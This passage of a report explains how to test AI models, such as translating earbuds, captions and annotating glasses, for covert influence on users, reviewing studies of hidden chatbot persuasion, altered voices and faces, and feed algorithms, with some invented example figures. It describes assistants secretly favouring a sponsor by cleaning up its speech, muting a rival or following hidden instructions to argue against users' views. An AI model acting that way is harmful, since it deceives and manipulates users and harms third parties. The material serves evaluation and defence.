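The assistant's summary raised the share who would sign by 18 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. The last column suggests why. The balanced summary came within 2 points of the recording, but with the same margin of error, the true difference could be as large as 10. An equivalence test would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming that the difference is under 5 points, even if there were no real difference.

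The recording is a useful but imperfect baseline, because someone who has listened for an hour may have forgotten the water pipe. If people given the balanced summary know more about the contract than people who heard the whole recording, a difference between the two groups' decisions may be an improvement.

Finally, the tester varies the order in three ways. Rearranging the speakers in the source shows whether a claim makes it into the summary because of its content or because it came early. Rearranging the summary's sentences shows how much the opening influences listeners. Playing the recording before the summary for some people and after it for others shows whether hearing the source can undo a tilt, as the user reviews did in the shopping experiment.

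Summaries shown during a meeting need a further test, because they can change the meeting they summarise. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two experiments in simulated social media discussions. People who saw AI summaries wrote better comments, but they took part less, and their comments became more similar in meaning to the summary. If the same happened at work, a summary that left out the three-year term after 20 minutes could make colleagues less likely to discuss it in the next 40, and the final summary would then be accurate without it. Research on live summaries has only begun. Pan, Wang and Li (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Time-Synchronized AI-Generated Video Summaries*, studied summaries synchronised with videos on the Chinese site Bilibili, but they looked at how viewers engage while watching,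 not at what they come to believe. A tester would have to assign whole meetings to have a live summary or not, and compare which points people raise after it first appears.

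## Testing captions, translation and altered sound

A user who doubts a summary of a recorded meeting can play the recording, but an ordinary conversation leaves nothing to replay. A deaf user reading captions, a traveller hearing a translation and someone whose earbuds filter out background voices all depend on the assistant's version. They can ask the speaker to repeat something, but only if they suspect a mistake.

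Suppose an office manager choosing a coffee supplier talks to two Spanish-speaking exporters at a trade fair, and one of them sponsors the AI assistant that translates through the manager's earbuds. The sponsor's representative says in Spanish, "We could, well, I think we could deliver by March." The manager hears, "We could deliver by March." The translation adds nothing false, but it drops the hesitation that might have led the manager to ask for a guarantee. If the assistant keeps the rival exporter's hesitations, the rival will seem less reliable.

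### How earbuds select sounds

Veluri, Itani and colleagues built a headset that lets the wearer choose which kinds of sound to hear (*Semantic Hearing*, 2023). Its noise-cancelling headphones block as much outside sound as they can. Microphones at both ears send the original sound to a phone, where a neural network extracts the kinds the wearer has chosen from a list of 20, such as speech, sirens or birdsong. The headphones then play only those.

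To match what the wearer sees, the sound has to arrive within 20 to 50 milliseconds. The network therefore processes sound in 10-millisecond slices, each of which takes about 6.6 milliseconds on an iPhone 11. It raised the power of the wanted sound relative to everything else by an average of 7.17 decibels, or roughly fivefold. Listeners could tell where the extracted sounds came from about as well as they could with clean recordings. The sounds left after filtering can therefore still seem to come from the right places, which gives the wearer little reason to suspect that others are missing.

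*Look Once to Hear* (2024) describes headphones that select a person instead of a kind of sound. The wearer looks at someone for three to five seconds, and the headphones then play only that person's voice, even after the wearer turns away. In both prototypes, the wearer chooses what to hear. The University of Washington, where both teams worked, contrasted this with Apple's AirPods Pro of the time, which adjusted sound levels automatically during conversations but gave the wearer little control over whom to hear.

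An operator that controlled this choice could favour the sponsor without silencing anyone. Suppose both exporters' voices reach the manager at 60 decibels, in a hall with 55 decibels of background noise. Lowering the rival's voice by 10 decibels makes it sound roughly half as loud and puts it 5 decibels below the noise instead of 5 above it. The manager will miss some of the words and may conclude that the rival mumbles. Unlike an outline around a packet, a quieter voice doesn't seem like something the assistant added.

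Such a filter processes sound in 10-millisecond slices, which are much shorter than a word, so it can control who is audible but can't wait for the content of what they say. Captions and translations arrive later, so the software has time to treat a sentence differently because of its content.

### Changing a voice or face as people talk

Some researchers have secretly altered voices and faces during live speech. Because these experiments change the signal itself instead of annotating it, they show what covert mediation can do, but not what captions do.

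In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states* (2016), Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues had people read a story aloud while hearing their own voices through headphones. About 100 people took part, according to Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice*. Software gradually made each voice sound happier, sadder or more afraid. Only 14% of participants detected the change, but participants' moods shifted toward the emotion in the altered voice, as measured by questionnaires and by how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of arousal.

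Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, made the voice alteration easier to detect by changing its direction every few minutes. Forty-eight people described aloud how they would feel in 36 situations, such as receiving bad news. Software raised the pitch of their voices by half a semitone to make them sound happy, or lowered it by 0.7 of a semitone to make them sound sad, and also changed the tone. This altered how people thought they would feel, but the effect disappeared among those who noticed the change or unconsciously adjusted their voices to counteract it. The researchers could not randomly assign people to notice, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways.

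Neither experiment measured a purchase or any other practical decision. *DAVID*, which describes the voice-changing software, proposes a test that would come closer. People would read one text aloud with their voice made to sound happier and another with it made to sound sadder, then judge both texts. A tester could use descriptions of two coffees. The method is relevant to earbuds that let outside sound through, because they can also carry the wearer's own voice.

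The experiment closest to an assisted conversation used video dates. In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) recruited 31 single people for 60 four-minute dates. Software slightly reshaped each person's mouth and face so that their partner saw them smiling either more or less than they really were. Nothing in the participants' comments suggested that they had noticed the changes.

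When the software increased a partner's smile, people were more likely to think the partner wanted to see them again. The difference was 0.33 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.25. Partners felt most attracted to each other when the software increased both smiles. But people didn't rate partners with increased smiles as smiling significantly more, so asking users what they saw may not reveal what influenced them.

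The experiment was small. Because every date involved altered faces, it compared more smiling only with less smiling, and an increased smile might have less effect when compared with an unaltered face. Attraction after a four-minute date may also be easier to change than a buyer's view of a supplier.

### How captions and translation change a speaker

Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, tested the effect of removing a speaker's hesitations from text. They made two transcripts of each of 80 excerpts from American telephone conversations, one with every "uh", aside and false start and one without them. Eighteen people named the emotions they perceived and rated their strength, and nobody judged the same excerpt in more than one form.

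| Version | Share of emotions that were negative | Average strength of negative emotions, from 0 to 5 | Raters' agreement on the overall tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 30% | 2.49 | 60.5% |
| Word-for-word transcript | 39% | 2.68 | 60.6% |
| Cleaned transcript | 34% | 2.78 | 67.3% |

Züfle and colleagues conclude that removing hesitations amplifies negative emotion, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The transcript version accounted for only about 1% of the variation in emotional strength, and the cleaned transcript produced a smaller share of negative emotions than the word-for-word one. The agreement figures in the last column may matter more to a tester. People agreed most about the cleaned text, which had the least information about how the speaker felt, so agreement among readers doesn't show that a caption is faithful.

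The researchers also had people mark errors in translations from four systems into eight languages. The systems dropped a hesitation or false start in 1,098 places, and added one or changed its type in 446. Instructions to keep hesitations helped some models and made others worse. Dropping them is often reasonable, since live captions are easier to read without every "um", but dropping them for one exporter and not the other would be hard to justify.

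Captions can also lose a speaker's tone of voice. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) gives the example of someone saying "Oh, that was a brilliant idea!" sarcastically. An interpreter can repeat the words in a sarcastic voice or say that the idea was terrible. A caption that repeats only the words may convey the opposite of what the speaker meant. The paper also describes the choice of whether to correct a speaker's grammar, which could make one exporter seem better educated than the other.

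According to *Is Prosody Lost in Translation?* (2026), researchers still know little about how well speech translation preserves prosody, the rhythm, stress and melody of speech. *StressTransfer* (2025) describes a system designed to preserve a speaker's emphasis, which did so more accurately than GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old. For written texts, *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025) found that human translators conveyed the feeling of the original better than machines did.

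The evidence on certainty and politeness is thinner. Züfle and colleagues point out that removing hesitations from dubbed speech can make a speaker sound more confident, but they asked raters about emotions, not confidence. A tester who wants to know whether an assistant made the sponsor sound more confident will have to measure perceived confidence.

### Errors that count against the speaker

There is better evidence that poor captions damage impressions of a speaker. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 Americans one-minute clips of talks by Indian entrepreneurs. Each person watched one clip with accurate subtitles and one with subtitles that contained errors. An AI voice tool gave the speakers an American or an Indian accent, so the same man could appear with either accent.

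Errors lowered ratings of the speaker from about 3.9 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, and ratings of the talk's content from about 4.2 to 3.8. Viewers also considered the speaker less knowledgeable, although he had said the same words. A 2024 study by Kim and colleagues had found no such effect, but it compared different speakers, and differences in their looks and manner could have hidden an effect.

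Kadoma and colleagues took the subtitles from the least accurate of seven services, with a word error rate of 31%. This is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number the speaker said. Viewers could also hear the talk and recognise many of the mistakes. A deaf user couldn't, and might believe the exporter said "we can deliver" when the actual words were "we can't deliver". *Empowering the Deaf and Hard of Hearing Community* (2024) warns that even an error rate of 0.1% could cause someone to misread something critical. At 150 words a minute, that would be nine errors an hour.

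The accent made no significant difference to the penalty for errors, but the margin of error allowed for a difference of about 0.24 points either way, more than half the penalty. The artificial American accent also may not have been fully convincing. Equal penalties would still harm some speakers more if the software made more errors with them. Kadoma and colleagues cite work by Koenecke and colleagues in which commercial systems made more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers, even when both said the same phrases.

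### Comparing the original with the mediated version

For the trade fair, the tester needs judges who understand both Spanish and English. The tester records each exporter's staff answering 50 questions about delivery, price and quality. Judges hear each answer in one of three randomly assigned forms: the original Spanish, a careful human translation or the assistant's translation. They rate how certain, polite, warm and competent the speaker seems, and write down what the speaker promised. As in the telephone experiment, no judge should hear the same answer twice.

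The human translation is needed because even a good translation can change an impression. For example, a request that is polite in Spanish may sound blunt in literal English. The same synthetic voice should read both translations, unless the tester also wants to measure the effect of the voice. In these invented results, judges rated certainty from 1 to 7.

| Speaker | Original Spanish | Human translation | Assistant's translation |
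|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's staff | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Rival's staff | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

The assistant's translation made the sponsor's staff sound 0.7 points more certain than the human translation did, and the rival's staff 0.1 points less certain, a gap of 0.8 points. If the assistant's effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 0.4 points.

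This doesn't yet show that sponsorship was the cause. The sponsor's staff may hesitate in ways the software tends to delete, or speak a dialect it handles better. A paired-scene test can separate these explanations by using the same recordings with the other exporter as the sponsor. If the same speakers keep their advantage after the switch, sponsorship doesn't explain it, but it still harms the rival.

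Captions need a similar test, with hearing judges. Some hear the recording, some read an exact transcript and some read the assistant's captions. Comparing the three groups shows how much of any change comes from turning speech into text and how much from the assistant's editing. Deaf users should also read the captions, because hearing judges may not notice which mistakes would mislead someone who can't check them against the sound. An AI judge would be a poor substitute for either group. In the telephone experiment, GPT-5.2's ratings correlated with people's at 0.35, while people's ratings correlated with each other's at 0.54.

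To check for unequal errors, the tester should have speakers with different accents read the same script. The tester calculates each group's word error rate, then separately counts errors that change a name, a number, a condition or a "not", and records whether each one helps or hurts the speaker. A sponsoring exporter and its rival could have the same error rate even if the sponsor's errors mostly turned "might" into "will" and the rival's mostly turned "will" into "might".

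A tester can first measure filtered sound without judges. Veluri and colleagues put a small microphone inside a headphone cup to measure how much noise the headphones removed. The tester could do the same while loudspeakers play two voices at equal volume, then switch the sponsorship and measure again. Listeners should also repeat what each voice said, because a small drop in volume can matter a lot in a noisy hall but hardly at all in a quiet office.

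### The person who doesn't know about the captions

The rival exporter may not know about the captions and so can't correct them, just as a person the glasses label may not know about the label. Gao and colleagues note in a review that smart glasses can benefit the wearer without supporting the agency of the person the wearer is talking to.

The video dates show how mediation can affect this person. People's ratings of a date depended partly on how the software altered their own face, even though only their partner could see the alteration. When the software increased a woman's smile, some of the resonances that shape vowel sounds also rose in the man's voice. The woman was talking to a man who was reacting to an expression she hadn't made. If the assistant makes the rival exporter sound unsure, the manager may similarly ask tougher questions or end the conversation early, and the exporter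 won't know why.

Delay can do similar damage. *Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings* (2025) describes an early study by Hara and Iqbal of translated video calls, in which errors frustrated people and delays disrupted turn-taking. Someone who seems to interrupt or to pause too long before answering may just be waiting for the software.

Knowing about the captions brings other problems. Kadoma and colleagues cite a study by Wenzel and colleagues in which speech recognition errors made Black speakers more self-conscious than white speakers and lowered their self-esteem more. In another study they cite, non-native English speakers feared that using captions at academic conferences would make them look less competent.

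A test of the assistant should therefore collect data from both people in the conversation. Pairs of people who have agreed to take part in research on communication tools hold a short negotiation, and the tester randomly assigns each pair to have the assistant on or off. Afterwards, both people rate the conversation and each other. The tester can also borrow two steps from Arias-Sarah and colleagues, who asked participants whether the video link had allowed people to make a fair impression and told everyone at the end how the software had altered their faces.

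The tester can then show the captions to the people who were speaking and ask which ones they would have corrected. If the rival's staff object to 12 of 50 captions and the sponsor's staff to 3 of 50, the difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Some people may object because they regret what they said, so someone who doesn't know which exporter is the sponsor should check each objection against the recording.

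## Measuring influence that builds up over weeks

The tests of highlights, labels, summaries and captions described so far take about an hour, but people may wear an assistant every day for years. Influence too small for a short test to detect could still matter if it accumulates.

Extra sales can add up even if the user's preferences never change. If outlining the sponsored coffee makes users choose it 3 more times in every hundred, a user who buys 100 packets will buy about 3 extra from the sponsor, even if the last outline is no more persuasive than the first. A large enough one-day test can estimate that effect, but it can't detect drift, in which users gradually come to prefer the sponsored coffee even when they aren't wearing the glasses.

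Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day's label raises a user's opinion of the sponsored coffee by 0.01 SD. If a share r of the effect survives from one day to the next, the total after n days is:

0.01 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

| Share surviving each day | Effect on day 1 | Effect after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.01 SD | 0.56 SD |
| 90% | 0.01 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 50% | 0.01 SD | 0.02 SD |

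A one-day test would give the same answer in all three cases. The table is also accurate only if every label works as well as the first. Users may stop reading or start to distrust a label they have seen 50 times, and anyone who has bought the coffee can judge it by its taste instead. A one-day test can therefore overestimate lasting influence as well as underestimate it.

Studies of AI assistants seldom last long enough to measure influence that builds up over weeks. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a self-described longitudinal study, 992 people asked language models for advice once a day for five days. Personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information, but five days is too short to distinguish a lasting change from the effect of an assistant's novelty.

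### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a much longer experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, and then the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

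The researchers gave the chatbot used by 1,422 people hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The chatbot was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers paid participants for each of the eight weeks in which they held at least ten conversations.

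| Movement towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Share taking the chatbot's side on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which detects only movement in the expected direction. In a two-sided test it would be borderline. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because people answered straight after it, before its effect could fade. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD lasted.

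One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks the topic had not come up for two thirds of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic subjects to talk about, but 40% of the group still finished the study without a single mention of basic income.

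Missing the topic doesn't fully explain the small covert effect. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving an argument from the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on those who received one, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

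Repetition didn't seem to increase the effect either. Weekly surveys found no significant effect in any week and no sign of growth. Velez and colleagues also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the first group. However, a comparison of about two persuasive conversations with about one is weak evidence about the effect of fifty.

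The influence seems to have faded. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one within a week. These people also differed in how they used the chatbot, so timing may not explain the difference in effect. A pilot study gives better evidence. During the four weeks of familiarisation, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to praise social media or describe it in a balanced way, and paid participants to discuss the subject. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD at first, 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks, when the difference was no longer significant.

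The pilot's effect shrank by about 16% a week between the first and second measurements. If new arguments each week added the same amount and faded at that rate, the total effect would level off at about six times that of a single week. The basic income experiment found no such growth, but it delivered far too few arguments to rule it out.

### Whether an annotating assistant would have more openings

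A chatbot can raise a subject only when the conversation turns to something related, whereas glasses can comment on whatever the user walks past. The covert group averaged just over two conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks. A user who passed a coffee shelf or a café every day would give the glasses 56 chances to comment in the same time. The annotation would also appear as the user was choosing, so its influence would need to last only a few seconds, and the fading of that influence would protect the user much less than it protected the voters. This is an inference from how the devices work, and no experiment described here has compared a chatbot with an annotating assistant over weeks.

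There are good arguments against this. A street offers many chances to promote coffee but few to promote basic income, so an operator with a political aim would still have to wait for a relevant poster or headline. Even people who received the chatbot's arguments hardly changed their views, and a five-word label contains less argument than the chatbot's 54 words. Someone who sees the same shelf every day may already have a favourite coffee and ignore the outline. Frequent promotion is also easier to notice. After only a couple of mentions each, people in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher for "trying to persuade" than the ordinary chatbot's users did, and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it.

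The inference is therefore more plausible for on-the-spot purchases than for lasting opinions. A builder shouldn't use 0.034 SD as an estimate for either, because the number of openings and the kind of message would both differ.

### What experiments on social media feeds found

Social media feeds resemble an annotating assistant in that they determine what people see many times a day without having to argue for anything. But a feed consists of whole messages from other people, and most of the feed experiments measured political attitudes, so their effect sizes don't carry over directly to an assistant's labels on products such as coffee.

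Two studies during the 2020 US election found that changing people's social media feeds had little effect on polarisation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic feed. Over three months, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) made posts from politically like-minded sources less prominent and also found no effect on polarisation.

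A more targeted change did have an effect within days. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. After three days without changes, the extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms down the feed for some people and up for others, for a week. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both margins of error were only slightly smaller than the effects. At the end, 74% of those asked said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience.

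The longest of these experiments ran for six months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, with changes such as added news or more posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD, including a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one. The researchers found significant effects on three of their ten main outcomes. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result, so the polarisation finding needs repeating, although the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, which supports it. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on computers, so people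 still saw their normal feeds on their phones.

An experiment on X's own algorithm helps explain why some earlier results were null. In 2023, X users could choose an algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on the views of people who had already been using it.

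Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm led new users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss the algorithm's earlier influence. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

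Similarly, if an annotating assistant's outlines led a user to buy the sponsored coffee several times, the assistant might store the coffee as a favourite and keep recommending it after the sponsorship ended.

### Why the results differ

Whether researchers find an effect can depend on what they measure. X's algorithm changed views on current events but had no significant effect on party loyalty or on feelings towards the parties. Similarly, a user might start buying the sponsored coffee without thinking any better of the company, and a tester who asked only about the company would miss the effect.

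The timing of the question matters too. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale while using the feed, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions. That survey did show an effect on warmth towards the other party, though the researchers asked only once, a day after the treatment ended.

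Longer experiments did not consistently produce larger effects. A week of reordering changed warmth by about 2 degrees, six months of other changes narrowed the party gap by 1.5, and three months of chronological feeds had no significant effect. These experiments changed different things in different years, so comparing them can't show that influence wears off, but it also doesn't support the idea that influence grows in proportion to time. Replacing a whole feed also changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. In the 2020 study, the chronological feed showed people more political content but, on Facebook, less uncivil content.

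### Estimating changes in what people want

A purchase can't show whether the user's taste has changed, because they may have come to like the sponsored coffee or may just be following the outline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict changes in taste before a company releases a recommender, and shows how to train the recommender to avoid causing them.

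The method starts with records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A neural network learns to infer people's current preferences from this history, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To test a new recommender, the software infers a user's preferences, lets the recommender choose what to show, simulates the user's response, adds it to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how preferences would change.

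The next step is to compare the forecast with preferences that the designers consider safe. For each item the user chooses, the software calculates:

value under the shifted preferences − value under the safe preferences

Suppose a user buys the sponsored coffee every week and, after the assistant has outlined it many times, values it at 8 out of 10. Without the assistant, they would have valued it at 5. Each purchase adds the difference of 3 to the total, which reaches 24 after eight purchases. A large total is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

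Carroll and colleagues treat two sets of preferences as safe, the ones the user started with and the ones the user would have developed "naturally". They penalise shifts by rewarding the recommender for choices that the user would value under current, initial and natural preferences alike. With equal weights, the sponsored coffee might score 8 under current preferences and 5 under each of the others, for a total of 18, while a rival that the user values at 7 under all three would total 21. The penalised recommender would choose the rival, whereas one trained only on current preferences would choose the sponsored coffee.

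In a simulation, the researchers trained recommenders to maximise engagement over time, with and without the penalty. The figures are total scores for what the simulated users chose.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement somewhat but kept users' preferences much closer to what they were at the start. The researchers designed the simulation to reward shifting people's preferences, so it can't show how often real recommenders do this.

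In a version where the recommenders trained on the learned model of users, that model also overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, giving 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher. A builder could use such a model to choose between two designs, but not to certify that either design's influence is below a fixed limit.

The hardest part is deciding what "natural" means. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would measure how preferences change in someone who can see and consider everything available. No such person exists, so they substitute a user whose recommender picks items at random. But random recommendations also influence preferences. If 70% of the coffees on sale are dark roasts, random outlines will mostly promote dark roasts. Initial preferences are no better a standard, because people learn, and earlier recommendations may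 already have shaped what they want. An assistant that taught users to compare prices by weight would move them away from their initial preferences and might incur a penalty.

Testers can observe how people's tastes develop without annotations, because glasses can show nothing and the wearer still sees the shelf. A feed has to show something, so testers would have to simulate how tastes develop without its influence. The shop's displays and advertising still influence people who see no annotations, but their tastes provide a baseline for measuring the assistant's own influence.

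For highlights, the method's rule linking preferences to choices has to allow for coffees the user never noticed. Otherwise, the model will count a purchase caused by an outline as a change in taste. Periods without annotation also help distinguish the two. If the user keeps buying the coffee when the outline is gone, a change in taste or habit is more likely.

### How many people a test needs

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

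n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Effect to detect | Size | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 120 |
| Switching on X's algorithm | 0.12 SD | 1,090 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 SD | 13,600 |
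| The invented effect of one day's label | 0.01 SD | 157,000 |

Detecting an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people, so an experiment designed to measure open persuasion would almost certainly miss covert persuasion.

Velez and colleagues could use only 2,566 people in their main comparison because they had measured each person's view of basic income several times beforehand, which let them remove much of the ordinary variation between people. Their standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate, was 0.018 SD instead of the 0.040 SD that a simple comparison would have given. This reduced uncertainty as much as having about five times as many participants. The same improvement would reduce the 13,600 to about 2,800. Even so, if the true effect is 0.034 SD, a repeat of their experiment would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting it with a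 two-sided test.

Recording many purchases per user helps too, but less than it might seem, because people tend to buy the same coffee again. With m choices per user and a correlation of ρ between one user's choices, the tester can multiply the number of users needed by:

(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

For 16 choices and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.53. Detecting a rise from 24% to 27% would then require about 1,760 users per group instead of 3,300.

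A builder who wants to show that drift is negligible needs an equivalence test. Even if there is no drift, an 80% chance of confirming that it is smaller than 0.05 SD in either direction requires about 6,900 people in each group. Better measurements beforehand would also reduce this number.

The tester also has to allow for people who drop out. In the chatbot experiment, 19% of participants didn't answer the final survey, so a test that needs 2,800 people in each group at the end should start with about 3,500. Dropout can be much higher over a longer period. Stray and colleagues had 9,386 people in their sample but only 3,739 responses to the last survey.

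### A long-run test at the coffee shelf

The tester should recruit people who have never used the assistant, since the experiment on X suggests that taking it away from existing users may reveal little. For the first two weeks, everyone wears the glasses without annotations while the tester records what they buy and what they think of each coffee. The tester then randomly assigns them to three groups. One continues without annotations, one gets outlines that follow the user's criteria, and one gets outlines that favour the sponsor.

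The annotated phase lasts twelve weeks, because Stray and colleagues report that users generally take about three months to adjust to changes in an algorithm. Every fourth week, the glasses show no annotations to anyone. The annotations stay off after week twelve, and the tester follows up for another three months.

The following results are invented. They assume that 3,300 people in each group remain until the end and that the tester records one choice per person in each period.

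| Share choosing the sponsored coffee | No annotation | User's criteria | Sponsor's outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2, outlines off | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Week 3, outlines on | 24% | 21% | 27% |
| Week 13, outlines on | 24% | 18% | 31% |
| Week 14, outlines off | 24% | 20% | 28% |
| Week 26, outlines off | 24% | 20% | 25% |

In week 3, the outlines raised the sponsor's share by 3 points. By week 13, the gain was 7 points, and 4 of these remained the next week without any outlines. The outlines' immediate effect was therefore still about 3 points, and the other 4 came from a change in habit or taste that a one-day test could not have found. By week 26, only 1 point was left, which is within the margin of error of about 2 points.

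The outlines that followed users' criteria also had a lasting effect, in the other direction. If these users had asked for good value and learned to compare prices by weight, they would probably welcome the change. Because a lasting effect alone isn't a sign of manipulation, the tester should also ask people in both groups whether they endorse their new habits once they know how the assistant chose what to outline.

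These comparisons have to be between groups, because comparing each user's annotated weeks with their plain weeks would give only the 3 points and miss the change in habit. The tester should also erase any favourites the assistant stored during the sponsored phase, or run a separate group that keeps them, to find out whether the influence persists in the user or in the software.

To learn whether the effect of repetition builds up, the tester also has to randomly assign how often each person sees the annotation. One group might see the sponsor's outline on every visit, another on half of them and another on a tenth. As in the test of timed questions, the tester should analyze everyone in their original group, even if they turn the annotations off.

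The results would be easier to interpret if the software stayed the same for the whole test. If the operator has to update it, every group should get the update on the same day. The weekly questions should cover several products, since people asked about one coffee 26 times would guess what the test is about. As in the chatbot experiment, participants should know before they agree to take part that the annotations may be designed to influence them, although this may make them more wary than ordinary users.

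## Checking whether users notice and whether disclosure protects them

An operator may not be able to make an assistant safe just by adding a notice. A user can know about an annotation in several different ways, and experiments have produced mixed results on how much warnings help people resist influence.

### Four things a user might know

Suppose a user's glasses outline a sponsored packet of coffee. The user might know that the glasses drew the outline, that the glasses selected this packet over four others, that a sponsor paid for the outline, and that the outline changed what the user bought. Users can know some of these without knowing the others, so a tester needs a separate question or task for each.

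| What the user might know | Question or task | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| An annotation is present | "Which things in this picture did the glasses add?" | Compare the answers with what the glasses drew, and include some shelves with no additions |
| The assistant selected it | "Which of these facts did the glasses have but leave out?" | Compare the answers with the assistant's records, and include some facts it never had |
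| Whose interest it serves | "Who gains if you choose this packet?" | Compare the answers with the operator's contracts, and include some unpaid outlines |
| It changed their judgment | "Which packet would you have chosen without the outline?" | Compare the group's answers with the choices of users who saw no outline |

The tester should ask these questions after the user has chosen, because asking who gains warns the user. The tester should start with an open question such as "Why did you pick that one?"

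A tester can't check one person's answer to the last question, but can check the answers of a group. Suppose 310 of 1,000 users choose the sponsored coffee when the glasses outline it, compared with 240 of 1,000 who see no outline. The outline therefore led to about 70 extra choices. If 300 of the 310 say they would have chosen that coffee anyway, users have recognised the outline's effect in only about 10 of those 70 choices.

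*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) shows why the questions need separate scores. In the experiment, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, and about two thirds of them had a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

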